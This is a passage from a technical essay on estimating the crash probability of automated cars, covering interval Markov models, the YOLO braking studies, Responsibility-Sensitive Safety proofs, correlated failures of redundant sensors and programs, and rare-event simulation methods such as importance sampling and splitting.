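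Being closer to an obstacle is usually more dangerous, but not always, so the calculation can't safely keep only the nearest and fastest of the possible next cells, although that would be much faster. In one of their counterexamples, a car drives at 11 meters per second and can slow by 10 meters per second each second. Its chance of detecting the obstacle rises steadily from 0 at 20 meters to 100% at 0 meters. The car avoids a collision with probability 0.296 from 14 meters away and 0.315 from 13 meters. In both cases it must detect the obstacle at its first look, and it is more likely to do so from 13 meters.

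Cleaveland and colleagues found that dropping the supposedly safer cells made the calculation about ten times faster and usually changed the answer little. However, in a braking model small enough to check all 11,664 schedulers, the shortened calculation modestly understated the worst-case chance of a crash, giving 1.0% when the true value was 1.4%.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

An interval model replaces each transition probability with a range. Suppose tests show only that the three miss probabilities lie between 0.08 and 0.12, between 0.005 and 0.02, and between 0.0002 and 0.004. If misses are independent, the collision probability lies between 0.08 × 0.005 × 0.0002 = 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.12 × 0.02 × 0.004 = 9.6 × 10⁻⁶. The upper end is 120 times the lower end, although the widest of the three ranges spans only a factor of 20.

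*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines an interval MDP by a lower and an upper limit for every transition probability. Any probabilities within the limits are allowed, as long as those leaving a state under a given action add up to 1. The definition also assumes rectangularity, which means that each state can take its worst values regardless of the others. This keeps the calculation manageable, because the algorithm can solve each state separately while working backward. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), models without such an assumption can lead to difficult optimization problems. Rectangularity also makes the result somewhat pessimistic, because if the ranges reflect separate sampling errors, all three true values are unlikely to be at the bad end of their ranges.

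Analysts must also decide whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or can change over time, and whether to compute the worst case or the best, as *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains. Computing both extremes gives a range for the final probability.

Using a range for each probability does not correct for a state that leaves out something important. If engineers estimate the miss probability at 30 meters from all the images taken at that distance, they may get a narrow range around 0.01. The 50% chance of a miss after an earlier miss is far outside that range, and more images of the same kind would only make the range narrower.

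### An emergency brake in a simulator

The 2021 and 2025 studies by Cleaveland and colleagues apply these ideas to a car that approaches a stationary red Toyota Prius in the driving simulator CARLA. The car detects objects in images with YOLO, a widely used neural network, and brakes when YOLO reports an obstacle.

In the 2021 study, Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 180,500 images with known distances and estimated YOLO's detection probability for each 10-meter stretch of road. They estimated it separately for every combination of YOLO's last three results because successive detections are correlated, for example through the weather. The car braked only if YOLO had detected the obstacle in at least two of the last three images. In simulations where the car could brake from 160 meters at 20 meters per second, it crashed in 20 of 300 runs, or 6.7%. The calculated worst-case crash probability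 was higher, as a worst-case value should be.

The 2025 study uses a newer version of YOLO and adds confidence intervals. The data came from 500 drives toward the obstacle at a constant 6 meters per second, which produced about 181,000 images. Cleaveland and colleagues divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin. To be, say, 95% sure that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, they split the 5% allowance for error equally among the bins.

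They then widen the intervals, because the detection probability also changes within a bin. They fit a smooth curve to all the data and extend each interval at both ends by the curve's change across the bin. In their test with an artificial detector, the detection probability is 82% at 20 meters, 73% at 25 meters and 62% at 30 meters. The interval for a bin from 20 to 30 meters would therefore extend by about 20 percentage points at each end, and the interval for a bin from 20 to 25 meters by about 9. Narrower bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals start out wider.

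To check the result, the researchers ran the braking system 500 times from 50 meters at 20 meters per second. 330 of the runs ended in a crash, so the true crash probability was between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. For every bin width they tried, the range from their interval method contained the whole 62% to 70% range. The range from a simpler published method, which treats the measured detection rates as exact, never contained the true probability. Without the widening step, the interval method worked only for narrow bins.

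This is good evidence that measured detection rates need ranges around them. But the car crashes two times out of three, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method is for rare events. At a crash probability of 10⁻⁶, 500 runs would almost certainly contain no crash, and a range from 0 to 1% would contain the true probability but be useless to a regulator.

The ranges would also be hard to make narrow enough. Spreading 181,000 images over 210 meters gives roughly 4,300 per 5-meter bin. Even if YOLO never missed the obstacle in a bin, the upper limit on its miss probability would be about 0.17% before any widening. That calculation treats every image as an independent trial, although images taken a fraction of a second apart on the same drive are nearly identical. Counting each of the 500 drives as one trial raises the limit to about 1.5%.

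The 2025 model also ignores earlier detection results, so the detection probability depends only on the distance. The proof that its ranges are reliable assumes the perception system behaves this way. When two-thirds of runs ended in a crash, the widened ranges were evidently wide enough to cover the effect of any correlation between results. When a crash requires a long series of misses and should be very rare, the same simplification could cause the kind of error that made the estimate in the van example 25,000 times too optimistic.

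### A year of driving in eight states

Popov and colleagues model ordinary driving as a whole, in much less detail. Their model has eight states, because the car is either in an intersection or between intersections, moving either fast or slowly, and either braking or not. "Fast" means above 15 meters per second (about 34 miles per hour), where severe injuries become likely in a collision between cars. "Braking" means slowing by at least 2 meters per second each second, which they treat as the response to a hazard, such as a braking vehicle ahead.

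Within each braking state, the car has detected the hazard in time, detected it late or overlooked it. From there it can enter an absorbing accident state, which counts as serious if the car was moving fast and minor if it was moving slowly. The chain runs in continuous time, so each transition has a rate per hour instead of a probability per step. If the exits from a state have rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the car stays there for 1/(r₁ + r₂ + …) hours on average and then takes exit 1 with probability r₁/(r₁ + r₂ + …). A numerical solver computes the probability of an accident by any given time.

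The researchers estimated the rates of transition between the eight states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads with intersections. The published rates seem to be wrong. Each looks like one divided by the average time that drivers spent in a state before making that transition, which ignores how often they made it. For example, drivers went from fast driving in an intersection without braking to fast driving between intersections 2,599 times, and to braking at speed inside the intersection only twice. The listed rates are 948 per hour for the common transition and 1,800 per hour for the rare one, so the modeled car would make the rare one almost twice as often.

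In all, about 59% of the exits from this state would lead into braking, compared with 11% in the recordings. Popov and colleagues write in an appendix that they "initially ignored" the differences in how often transitions occur. If the mistake is real, the modeled car meets too many hazards, which by itself makes its accident probabilities too high.

To see which failures matter most, the researchers let one component fail at a time and computed the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of nonstop driving. The driving policy is the software that determines how the vehicle reacts to the perception software's output.

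| What can fail | Assumed failure | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Perception | overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |
| Driving policy | rate of 10⁻⁵ while facing a detected hazard | 0.012 | just over 0.02 |

Elsewhere the paper gives the last figure, for minor accidents, as just over 0.012, but the larger value fits its statement that the total exceeds 3%.

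The average German driver, the benchmark Popov and colleagues use, has 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour and so would have an 8.7% chance of at least one accident in 9,100 hours. The car's 3% chance is lower than that, although Popov and colleagues say it "seems to indicate poor safety". The comparison somewhat favors the car, because the model leaves out unavoidable accidents.

All the failure figures in the table, including the accident rates after timely and late detections, are assumptions rather than measurements. Judging by common image-recognition benchmarks, the researchers consider even one overlooked hazard in 1,000 very optimistic. They concluded from the values they tried that the driving policy matters far more than perception.

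That conclusion depends heavily on the values tested. The model assumes that the car notices an overlooked hazard after 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average, and in most of the experiments no accident can happen before then. In one experiment, the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000 and has accidents after a late detection at a rate of 10⁻³, the highest value tested. The probability of an accident in 9,100 hours is then only about 0.0001 for each severity. If the 10⁻³ rate is per hour, like the model's other rates, a hazard that lasts five seconds after a late detection leads to an accident about once in 700,000 times.

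This seems far too optimistic for a car that has just failed to notice the vehicle ahead braking. If one late detection in 1,000 ended in an accident, the combined probability would rise from about 0.02% to more than 10%, well above the 3% from the driving policy. Varying an unknown parameter can show what matters only if the range tested includes the true value.

Popov and colleagues point out that companies could estimate the missing rates by recording how many hazards do and don't lead to accidents, though the estimates would be rough if such accidents are rare.

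### Why the number of states explodes

Eight states are too few to represent a particular van on a particular street, but adding detail quickly increases the number of states. A model that tracks the car's distance from the van in 50 one-meter steps and the car's speed in 11 steps, from 0 to 10 meters per second, has 550 states. Recording whether the software detected the van in each of its last three attempts multiplies this by eight, to 4,400. Each additional moving road user multiplies the number again, because its position and speed can occur in any combination with the existing states.

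| Moving road users, including the car | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,400 |
| 2 | 2.4 million |
| 3 | 1.3 billion |
| 4 | 730 billion |

This is known as state explosion. Li and colleagues illustrate it with professors answering a scheduling poll. Each professor is away, filling in the poll or done, so N professors have 3ᴺ joint states. Twelve professors have 531,441, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Li and colleagues wrote a tool that runs the step-by-step calculation on graphics processors and is much faster than the established programs on models like this one. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of professors, but only in proportion to the number of time steps.

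A model with more states also needs more data. With n states there are up to n(n − 1) transitions, which is 56 for eight states and almost a million for a thousand. Popov and colleagues think their approach could handle tens of thousands of driving conditions, and that the main difficulty would be estimating the parameters. Their recordings already had too little data on some of the 56 transitions.

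In large models, many transition probabilities follow from physics or from rules that apply in many states, so engineers don't have to measure each one. They can also merge states that seem similar, but this can hide the dependence that matters most. For example, a car may need to detect a van twice before it brakes, and one miss may make another more likely. Some cars that are still driving at 30 meters have just missed the van, and others have just detected it. If a model puts them all in one state, it gives them the same average chance of missing the van next time, which makes a long series of misses look much rarer than it is.

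## Proofs, redundancy and the assumption of independent failures

A state model that covers every van, street and driver soon has too many states to compute. Engineers can still derive a small failure probability without listing the states, either by proving that the car won't cause a collision unless a stated assumption fails, or by combining the failure probabilities of the car's parts. Both methods produce very small probabilities from modest evidence, and both depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

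### A following distance with a proof

The best-known driving rules with a proof are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed them at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The simplest rule concerns a car following another in a single lane. It must stay far enough back to stop in time if the front car brakes hard. The minimum distance is

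d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During the response time the rear car may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it must brake by at least b. B is the hardest braking the rule expects from the front car. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

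Suppose both cars drive at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 meters per second per second. The rear car then needs up to 54.35 meters to stop and the front car 25, so the gap must be at least 29.35 meters.

Comparing stopping distances is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

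Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the minimum. The rear car must respond within ρ seconds and brake until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. If it stops with the gap still too small, it must stay stopped. The proof takes the dangerous moments in order. The car starts from a safe gap, a collision can only follow a dangerous moment, and the required response always leads to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for motion along the lane in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, so the algebra is very unlikely to be wrong.

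Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed them. They claim only that their car won't cause a collision, not that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another driver from swerving into it. Even the narrower claim depends on working sensors, software and brakes.

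### From a proof to a probability

Let C be the event that the car causes a collision during a stated exposure, such as an hour. The proof shows that C cannot happen while all the assumptions hold, so every run that contains C also contains a broken assumption. Therefore

P(C) ≤ P(some assumption fails) ≤ P(assumption 1 fails) + P(assumption 2 fails) + …

If the sensors misjudge a gap in one hour in a million and the brakes underperform in one hour in ten million, the car causes a collision in at most 1.1 hours per million. This limit holds even if the two failures tend to happen together, because adding probabilities, unlike multiplying them, does not require independence.

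Which assumptions belong in the sum depends on what counts as causing a collision. Under RSS, a driver who brakes harder than B is at fault, so the resulting crash doesn't count against the car behind. In the example, a front car that brakes at 10 instead of 8 meters per second per second stops in 20 meters instead of 25. A rear car at exactly the minimum gap, responding as slowly as the rule allows, would hit it at about 7 meters per second. Crash statistics would include that collision. Mobileye describes its goal for the driving policy as "zero events", but reaching zero depends partly on a definition of fault that excludes collisions like this one.

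Someone still has to estimate how often each assumption fails. The car's maker can estimate sensing errors from recorded drives and brake failures from tests. Recordings of traffic show how hard other drivers brake, although they contain few of the hardest stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. A higher B covers more drivers but requires a longer gap, up to the full 54.35 meters if the rear car must allow for the front car stopping instantly. Regulators can decide what a careful driver may reasonably expect, but estimating how often other drivers exceed it requires data.

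The sum also leaves out assumptions that nobody wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that accidents of modern aircraft came from flaws in the safety requirements, and that none came from a failure to check the system against them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

With the same limits, the rule gives a minimum distance of 17.35 meters for the car approaching the broken-down van at 10 meters per second. The car can't apply the rule if its software hasn't detected the van. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing mistakes, software bugs and hardware failures can still cause accidents, and aim for fewer than one such accident per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would require recording more than a billion hours of driving, so they split the sensing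 system into parts.

### Multiplying the parts

Engineers often combine the failure probabilities of parts in a fault tree, which starts from the bad event and works back to the failures that could produce it. At an "or" gate, any one of the failures below is enough, so their probabilities roughly add. At an "and" gate, all of them must happen, so their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

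Suppose a car has two sensing channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each channel overlooks a critical obstacle in one hour out of 10,000, and the car crashes only if both do. If the failures are independent, the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. If one in a hundred of the camera channel's failures also affects the other channel, the probability is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times higher.

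| Share of one channel's failures that also affect the other | Both fail, per hour | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 hours |
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |

The figure for independent failures also depends on the unit of time. Multiplying the probabilities per minute and adding up the 60 minutes gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour instead of 10⁻⁸. The right unit is roughly how long a failure lasts, since two failures at opposite ends of an hour do no harm. The 1% row stays at 10⁻⁶ in any unit, because shared failures happen together.

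To be 95% sure that the shared fraction is below 1%, engineers would need to see about 300 failures of one channel with none shared, which would take three million hours of driving. To show that the fraction is as low as independence implies, they would need 30,000 failures, or 300 million hours. Testing the whole car for a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ would take just as long.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) reach the same conclusion by another calculation in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, had argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates, and that the assumption isn't plausible enough to make without evidence.

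### Mobileye's calculation

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume full independence. They propose three sensing subsystems that decide by majority, and assume that the probability of any two failing together is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp², since there are three possible pairs. The same limit applies to "ghosts", dangers that aren't there, so the total is at most

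6cp²

With c = 1, subsystems that each fail once in about 77,000 hours would meet the 10⁻⁹ target. This is the basis for the paper's claim that about 10⁵ hours of data could replace 10⁹.

Their reasons for a small c are physical. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can interfere with it, and cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect different types of sensor to share fewer failures than two cameras would, but they don't give a value for c.

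*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020), written at Mobileye's parent company Intel, simply multiplies the two channels' hours between failures, so two channels that each go 10,000 hours give 100 million hours together. A fleet of 100 cars could test each channel in a few months. Only sensing failures that would make the car break an RSS rule count, so overlooking something far from the road doesn't matter. Weast calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times safer by the paper's own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving. In *True Redundancy*, Mobileye still advertises tens of thousands of hours of validation per channel instead of hundreds of millions for the whole system.

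Whether this works depends on how the shared fraction changes as the subsystems improve. In the example with a shared fraction of 1%, c is 100. If c stays at 100, each subsystem can fail at most about once in 770,000 hours, which is ten times as demanding as the requirement for independent failures but perhaps still feasible. If the shared fraction stays at 1%, c grows as p shrinks, and each subsystem can fail at most once in 60 million hours.

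Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognize handwritten letters and measured how often both made mistakes on the same inputs. With the same training data, the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.71. When failures are rare, this correlation is nearly the same as the fraction of one network's errors that the other also makes. Using different architectures barely changed the correlation, and using separate training data lowered it only to 0.58. With separate training data, each network was wrong on about 10% of the letters and both were wrong on about 6.5%, six times as many as independence predicts.

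Special training could bring the correlation down to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. Showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different angles, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more but not enough. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The networks were also far less accurate than a car's would have to be. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about Mobileye's channels, except that separate development alone doesn't make errors independent.

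They also estimate that, in their most favorable case, a direct test of a car's perception would need 1.5 trillion labeled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between the channels would raise it to 37 billion.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a beta-binomial model of dependent sensor errors. The model assumes that all sensors face the same situation and that the failure probability varies between situations. Sensors that fail independently in any given situation can therefore still fail together more often than they would if they were independent overall, just as low sun linked the repeated misses of a single detector. For two channels, the model gives the same result as Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, ρp + p², where ρ is now the correlation.

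Shared failures can also have causes other than weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy. Mobileye's separate channels should avoid some of these failures, but a fault in any map, clock or power supply they share could still affect both.

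The car also needs a rule for when its two channels disagree. Braking whenever either one reports an obstacle gives the lowest chance of a miss, but the car then also brakes for the false detections of both. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a test vehicle that relied on lidar for distances and used a stereo camera as a check, which helps only if the camera is right when the lidar is wrong.

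### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers used redundancy to try to make programs more reliable long before autonomous cars. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

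Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already run on several million.

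Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together, and a statistical test rejected the assumption of independent failures at the 99% level.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates for that experiment and for a later NASA-led experiment, which also rejected the assumption of independent failures. One can use these rates to calculate how much the programs' failures overlapped.

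| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 |
| Failure rate of one program | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Failure rate of three programs with a vote, if independent | 0.0000015 | 0.00011 |
| Measured failure rate of three programs with a vote | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Share of one program's failures that a second shares | at least 1.9% | at least 1.1% |

Three programs voting together failed about 18 times less often than a single program in the first experiment and 30 times less often in the second. But the first group failed about 27 times as often as independence predicts, and the second only about twice as often. The shared fraction was 1% to 2% in both, even though individual programs in the second experiment, NASA's, failed nearly nine times as often as those in the first. This is what we would expect if the shared fraction, rather than Mobileye's c, stays roughly constant.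 Two experiments are not much evidence, though, and sensing channels built on different physics may do better than programs written from one specification.

Programs could fail together without containing the same mistake, because the same unusual inputs sometimes triggered faults in unrelated parts of the programs. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and former students of his objected that the programming process had been casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. The NASA result strengthens this reply, because the NASA programmers used a method close to the one the critics recommended.

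Another objection was that when three programs give three different wrong answers, they don't mislead anyone, because the vote finds no majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on what the system can do without an answer. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the wing flaps disconnected when its two programs disagreed, and the crew had backup procedures. A car that stops whenever its channels disagree may avoid a collision, but it may also block an intersection, as the robotaxis in San Francisco did.

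Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again, because language models have made programs easier to write. Versions written by a single model could well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

### Random parts and systematic software

Some safety engineers object to any use of fault trees for software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that these methods come from hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause in the design and only a design change removes it. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and adds that doing so won't uncover the design flaws.

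A program's failures can still be treated as random because the inputs it receives are random. A program may fail every time on the same unusual image, but nobody knows when the car will next meet one. Popov treats road hazards and driving conditions as random in this way, and Knight and Leveson measured the failure rates of their fixed programs on random inputs.

This reply seems right that software can have a failure probability. But that probability depends on both the software and the exposure distribution, so an engineer can't look it up in a table of component failure rates, and the old figure may no longer apply after an update.

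The objection applies more strongly to multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose a car has two identical computers running the same detection software. If each computer breaks down in one hour out of 10,000, for unrelated reasons, the car loses both in about one hour out of 100 million. If the software misses a critical obstacle in one hour out of 10,000, the second copy misses it too, so the probability that both fail is still one in 10,000 per hour. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on the NASA experiment, makes the same distinction between parts that wear out and design faults.

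Khlaaf is also right that engineers can't tell the cause of failures from the failure rate alone. They need to know which inputs make the software fail if they want to fix it, and how often those inputs occur if they want to estimate its failure probability. They can try to find out both by running the software on many realistic situations.

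## Estimating the probability by simulation

Simulation can estimate a failure probability even when a model has too many states for direct calculation. In plain Monte Carlo simulation, an analyst runs the car's software in situations drawn at random from the exposure distribution and estimates the probability as the share of runs that end in a crash. Because this tests the software as a whole, the analyst does not have to assume that its parts fail independently. But a good car hardly ever crashes, so nearly every run provides little information.

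### How many runs plain simulation needs

Suppose that each run ends in a crash with probability p and that the analyst makes N independent runs. The number of crashes is then Np on average, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative error of the estimate:

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

The relative error therefore depends almost entirely on the expected number of crashes. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, and so about 100/p runs. If the car approaching the broken-down van crashes with probability 10⁻⁶, that is about 100 million simulated approaches. Even then, about a third of such estimates would be off by more than 10%.

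If N runs produce no crash, an analyst can conclude only that p is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling draws situations from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the distortion. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability under the proposal. The failure probability p is the sum of f(x) over all situations that end in a crash. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

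p = sum over crashes of q(x) × f(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the proposal, in which a crash has weight f(x)/q(x) and anything else counts as zero. The analyst can estimate it by running the simulator on N draws from q, adding up the weights of the runs that crashed, and dividing by N. If the proposal makes a situation 1,000 times more common than it really is, a crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash. The same method works for other random systems, such as a language model that generates text.

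The ideal proposal draws only situations that end in a crash, in the same proportions as in real use, so q(x) = f(x)/p for those and zero for the rest. Every run then has weight p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Building this proposal would require already knowing p and every situation that leads to a crash, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### A small example, and how it goes wrong

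Suppose a simulator has one random input, a standard normal variable, and the system fails if the input exceeds 5. The failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling needs about 350 million draws to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%.

If the proposal is a normal distribution centered on 5, about half of the draws are failures, and a draw of x has the weight e^(12.5 − 5x). The weight is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6. The mean squared contribution of a draw is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, or about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. That is 6.7 times p², so the relative variance of one draw is 5.7, and a 10% error takes 5.7/0.1² ≈ 570 draws.

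Suppose next that values below −5 are also failures, but the analyst doesn't know this. The true probability doubles to 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. The proposal centered on 5 produces a value below −5 only about once in 10²³ draws, so in practice it never does, and the estimate settles on 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, half the true answer. The error bars still shrink to 10% after 570 draws, because they reflect only the variation among the draws obtained. More draws from the same proposal would narrow the error bars further around the wrong value.

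The method is still correct on average because a draw below −5, if one occurred, would have a weight of at least 10¹⁶, enough to make up for all the draws that missed that region. But a practical number of draws is very unlikely to include one. Taking half of the draws around 5 and half around −5 fixes this and gives the correct answer after 570 draws, though only an analyst who suspects that the second region exists would do so.

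### When the error bars mislead in a driving test

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, faced a similar problem in a braking test. A simulated car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 meters behind, and must brake when the car in front stops. A small neural network imitates the errors of a real image detector, so the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images. The car crashes only if the detector misses the vehicle ahead many times in a row.

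| Method | Runs with a crash | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detector misses half the time, 100 runs | 77 of 100 | (2.6 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector misses half the time, 1,000 runs | 748 of 1,000 | (4.8 ± 2.2) × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned proposal | 52 of 100 | (5.0 ± 3.8) × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The proposal in which the detector misses half the time produces many crashes, and its error bar with 100 runs is under 20%. But its estimate is about 10³³ times lower than the learned proposal's, and it rises 18,000-fold with ten times as many runs. This proposal makes the detector fail at every distance, including those where a miss does no harm, so the crashes it produces would be extremely unlikely with the real detector. The learned proposal keeps the detector close to its real accuracy at safe distances and makes it worse only as the gap closes.

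Needless distortion can greatly increase the number of runs needed, because the weights from each time step are multiplied together. For example, shifting the proposal's random noise by one standard deviation at 90 time steps that don't affect the outcome multiplies the number of runs needed by about e⁹⁰, or 10³⁹.

The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is also hard to believe for a real car. In the simulation, the detector's errors are independent given the distance and a few other features, and the same assumption made the first estimate for the van far too low. If something completely hid the vehicle ahead on one approach in a million, the crash probability would be about 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times higher. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their list of features is probably incomplete, since it leaves out weather and time of day.

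### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Splitting, also called subset simulation, needs no proposal distribution. It reaches the rare event through a series of nested events, each of which is fairly common once the previous one has happened:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(failure given the last level)

In the example with the normal variable, 10% of draws exceed 1.28, and 10% of those also exceed 2.33. For each further level (3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75), 10% of the draws above the previous level exceed it. Of the draws above 4.75, 28.7% exceed 5. Multiplying the seven proportions gives 0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and the analyst never has to estimate a probability smaller than 0.1.

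To get enough draws above 1.28, the analyst starts with the draws already above it, changes each slightly at random, and accepts the change only if the result is still above 1.28 and passes a random check that keeps all values in their true proportions. If the draws at each level were independent, about 40,000 in total would give a 10% error. In practice the analyst needs more, because the changed copies resemble their originals.

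Splitting can also miss a failure region. It needs a score for how close each run came to failing, and it uses that score to choose which runs to continue from. If the score is the value itself, a draw of −4.9 ranks among the safest, and the method never gets below −5. Using the distance from zero as the score lets the method find both regions.

| Method | Draws for a 10% error | Result if values below −5 also fail |
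|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 350 million | correct |
| Proposal centered on 5 | 570 | half the true value |
| Half the draws around 5, half around −5 | 570 | correct |
| Splitting by value | about 40,000 | half the true value |
| Splitting by distance from zero | about 40,000 | correct |

The numbers of draws in the table apply when the analyst's method covers all the failures. Plain sampling is the only method that doesn't require the analyst to have any idea of where the failures are.

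### The first driving studies

By 2018, researchers were applying these methods to complete driving systems. That year, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated six cars on two kilometers of Interstate 80 in California. The software under test drove one car, and neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers drove the other five. The dangerous event was a very short time to collision, the time until two cars would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

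The researchers searched for a good proposal with the cross-entropy method. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones, shifts the proposal toward them and repeats. Under the resulting proposals, surrounding cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

For software that relied mainly on lidar, 100,000 runs from the learned proposal put the probability of the rarest event at (2.0 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁵. The same number of plain runs gave (2.0 ± 1.4) × 10⁻⁵, and 1.3 million plain runs gave (1.2 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵. However, learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 plain runs would have given an error of about 0.45 × 10⁻⁵, half that of the learned proposal. For software that drove from camera images, learning took only 20,000 runs and was worthwhile, with an error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for an equal number of plain test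 runs.

The event in this study was a time to collision below a threshold, which is not quite the same as a collision. The researchers measured that time from the center of the car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than front or rear collisions, and a strict threshold selected many sideswipes.

In studies from 2021 and 2023, Feng and colleagues applied machine learning to the surrounding traffic. Their background cars drive normally most of the time and make adversarial moves only at selected moments, which also helps keep the weights manageable.

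Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai that people were already using. They ran it in the simulator CARLA among five other cars, in varying weather, for up to ten seconds at a time. Using both splitting and 160,000 plain runs, they estimated that roughly one run in 10,000 would end in failure. At 20 meters per second, that is about one failure per 1,250 miles. For events this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with the same number of plain runs. For events more common than about one in 1,000, plain simulation was better.

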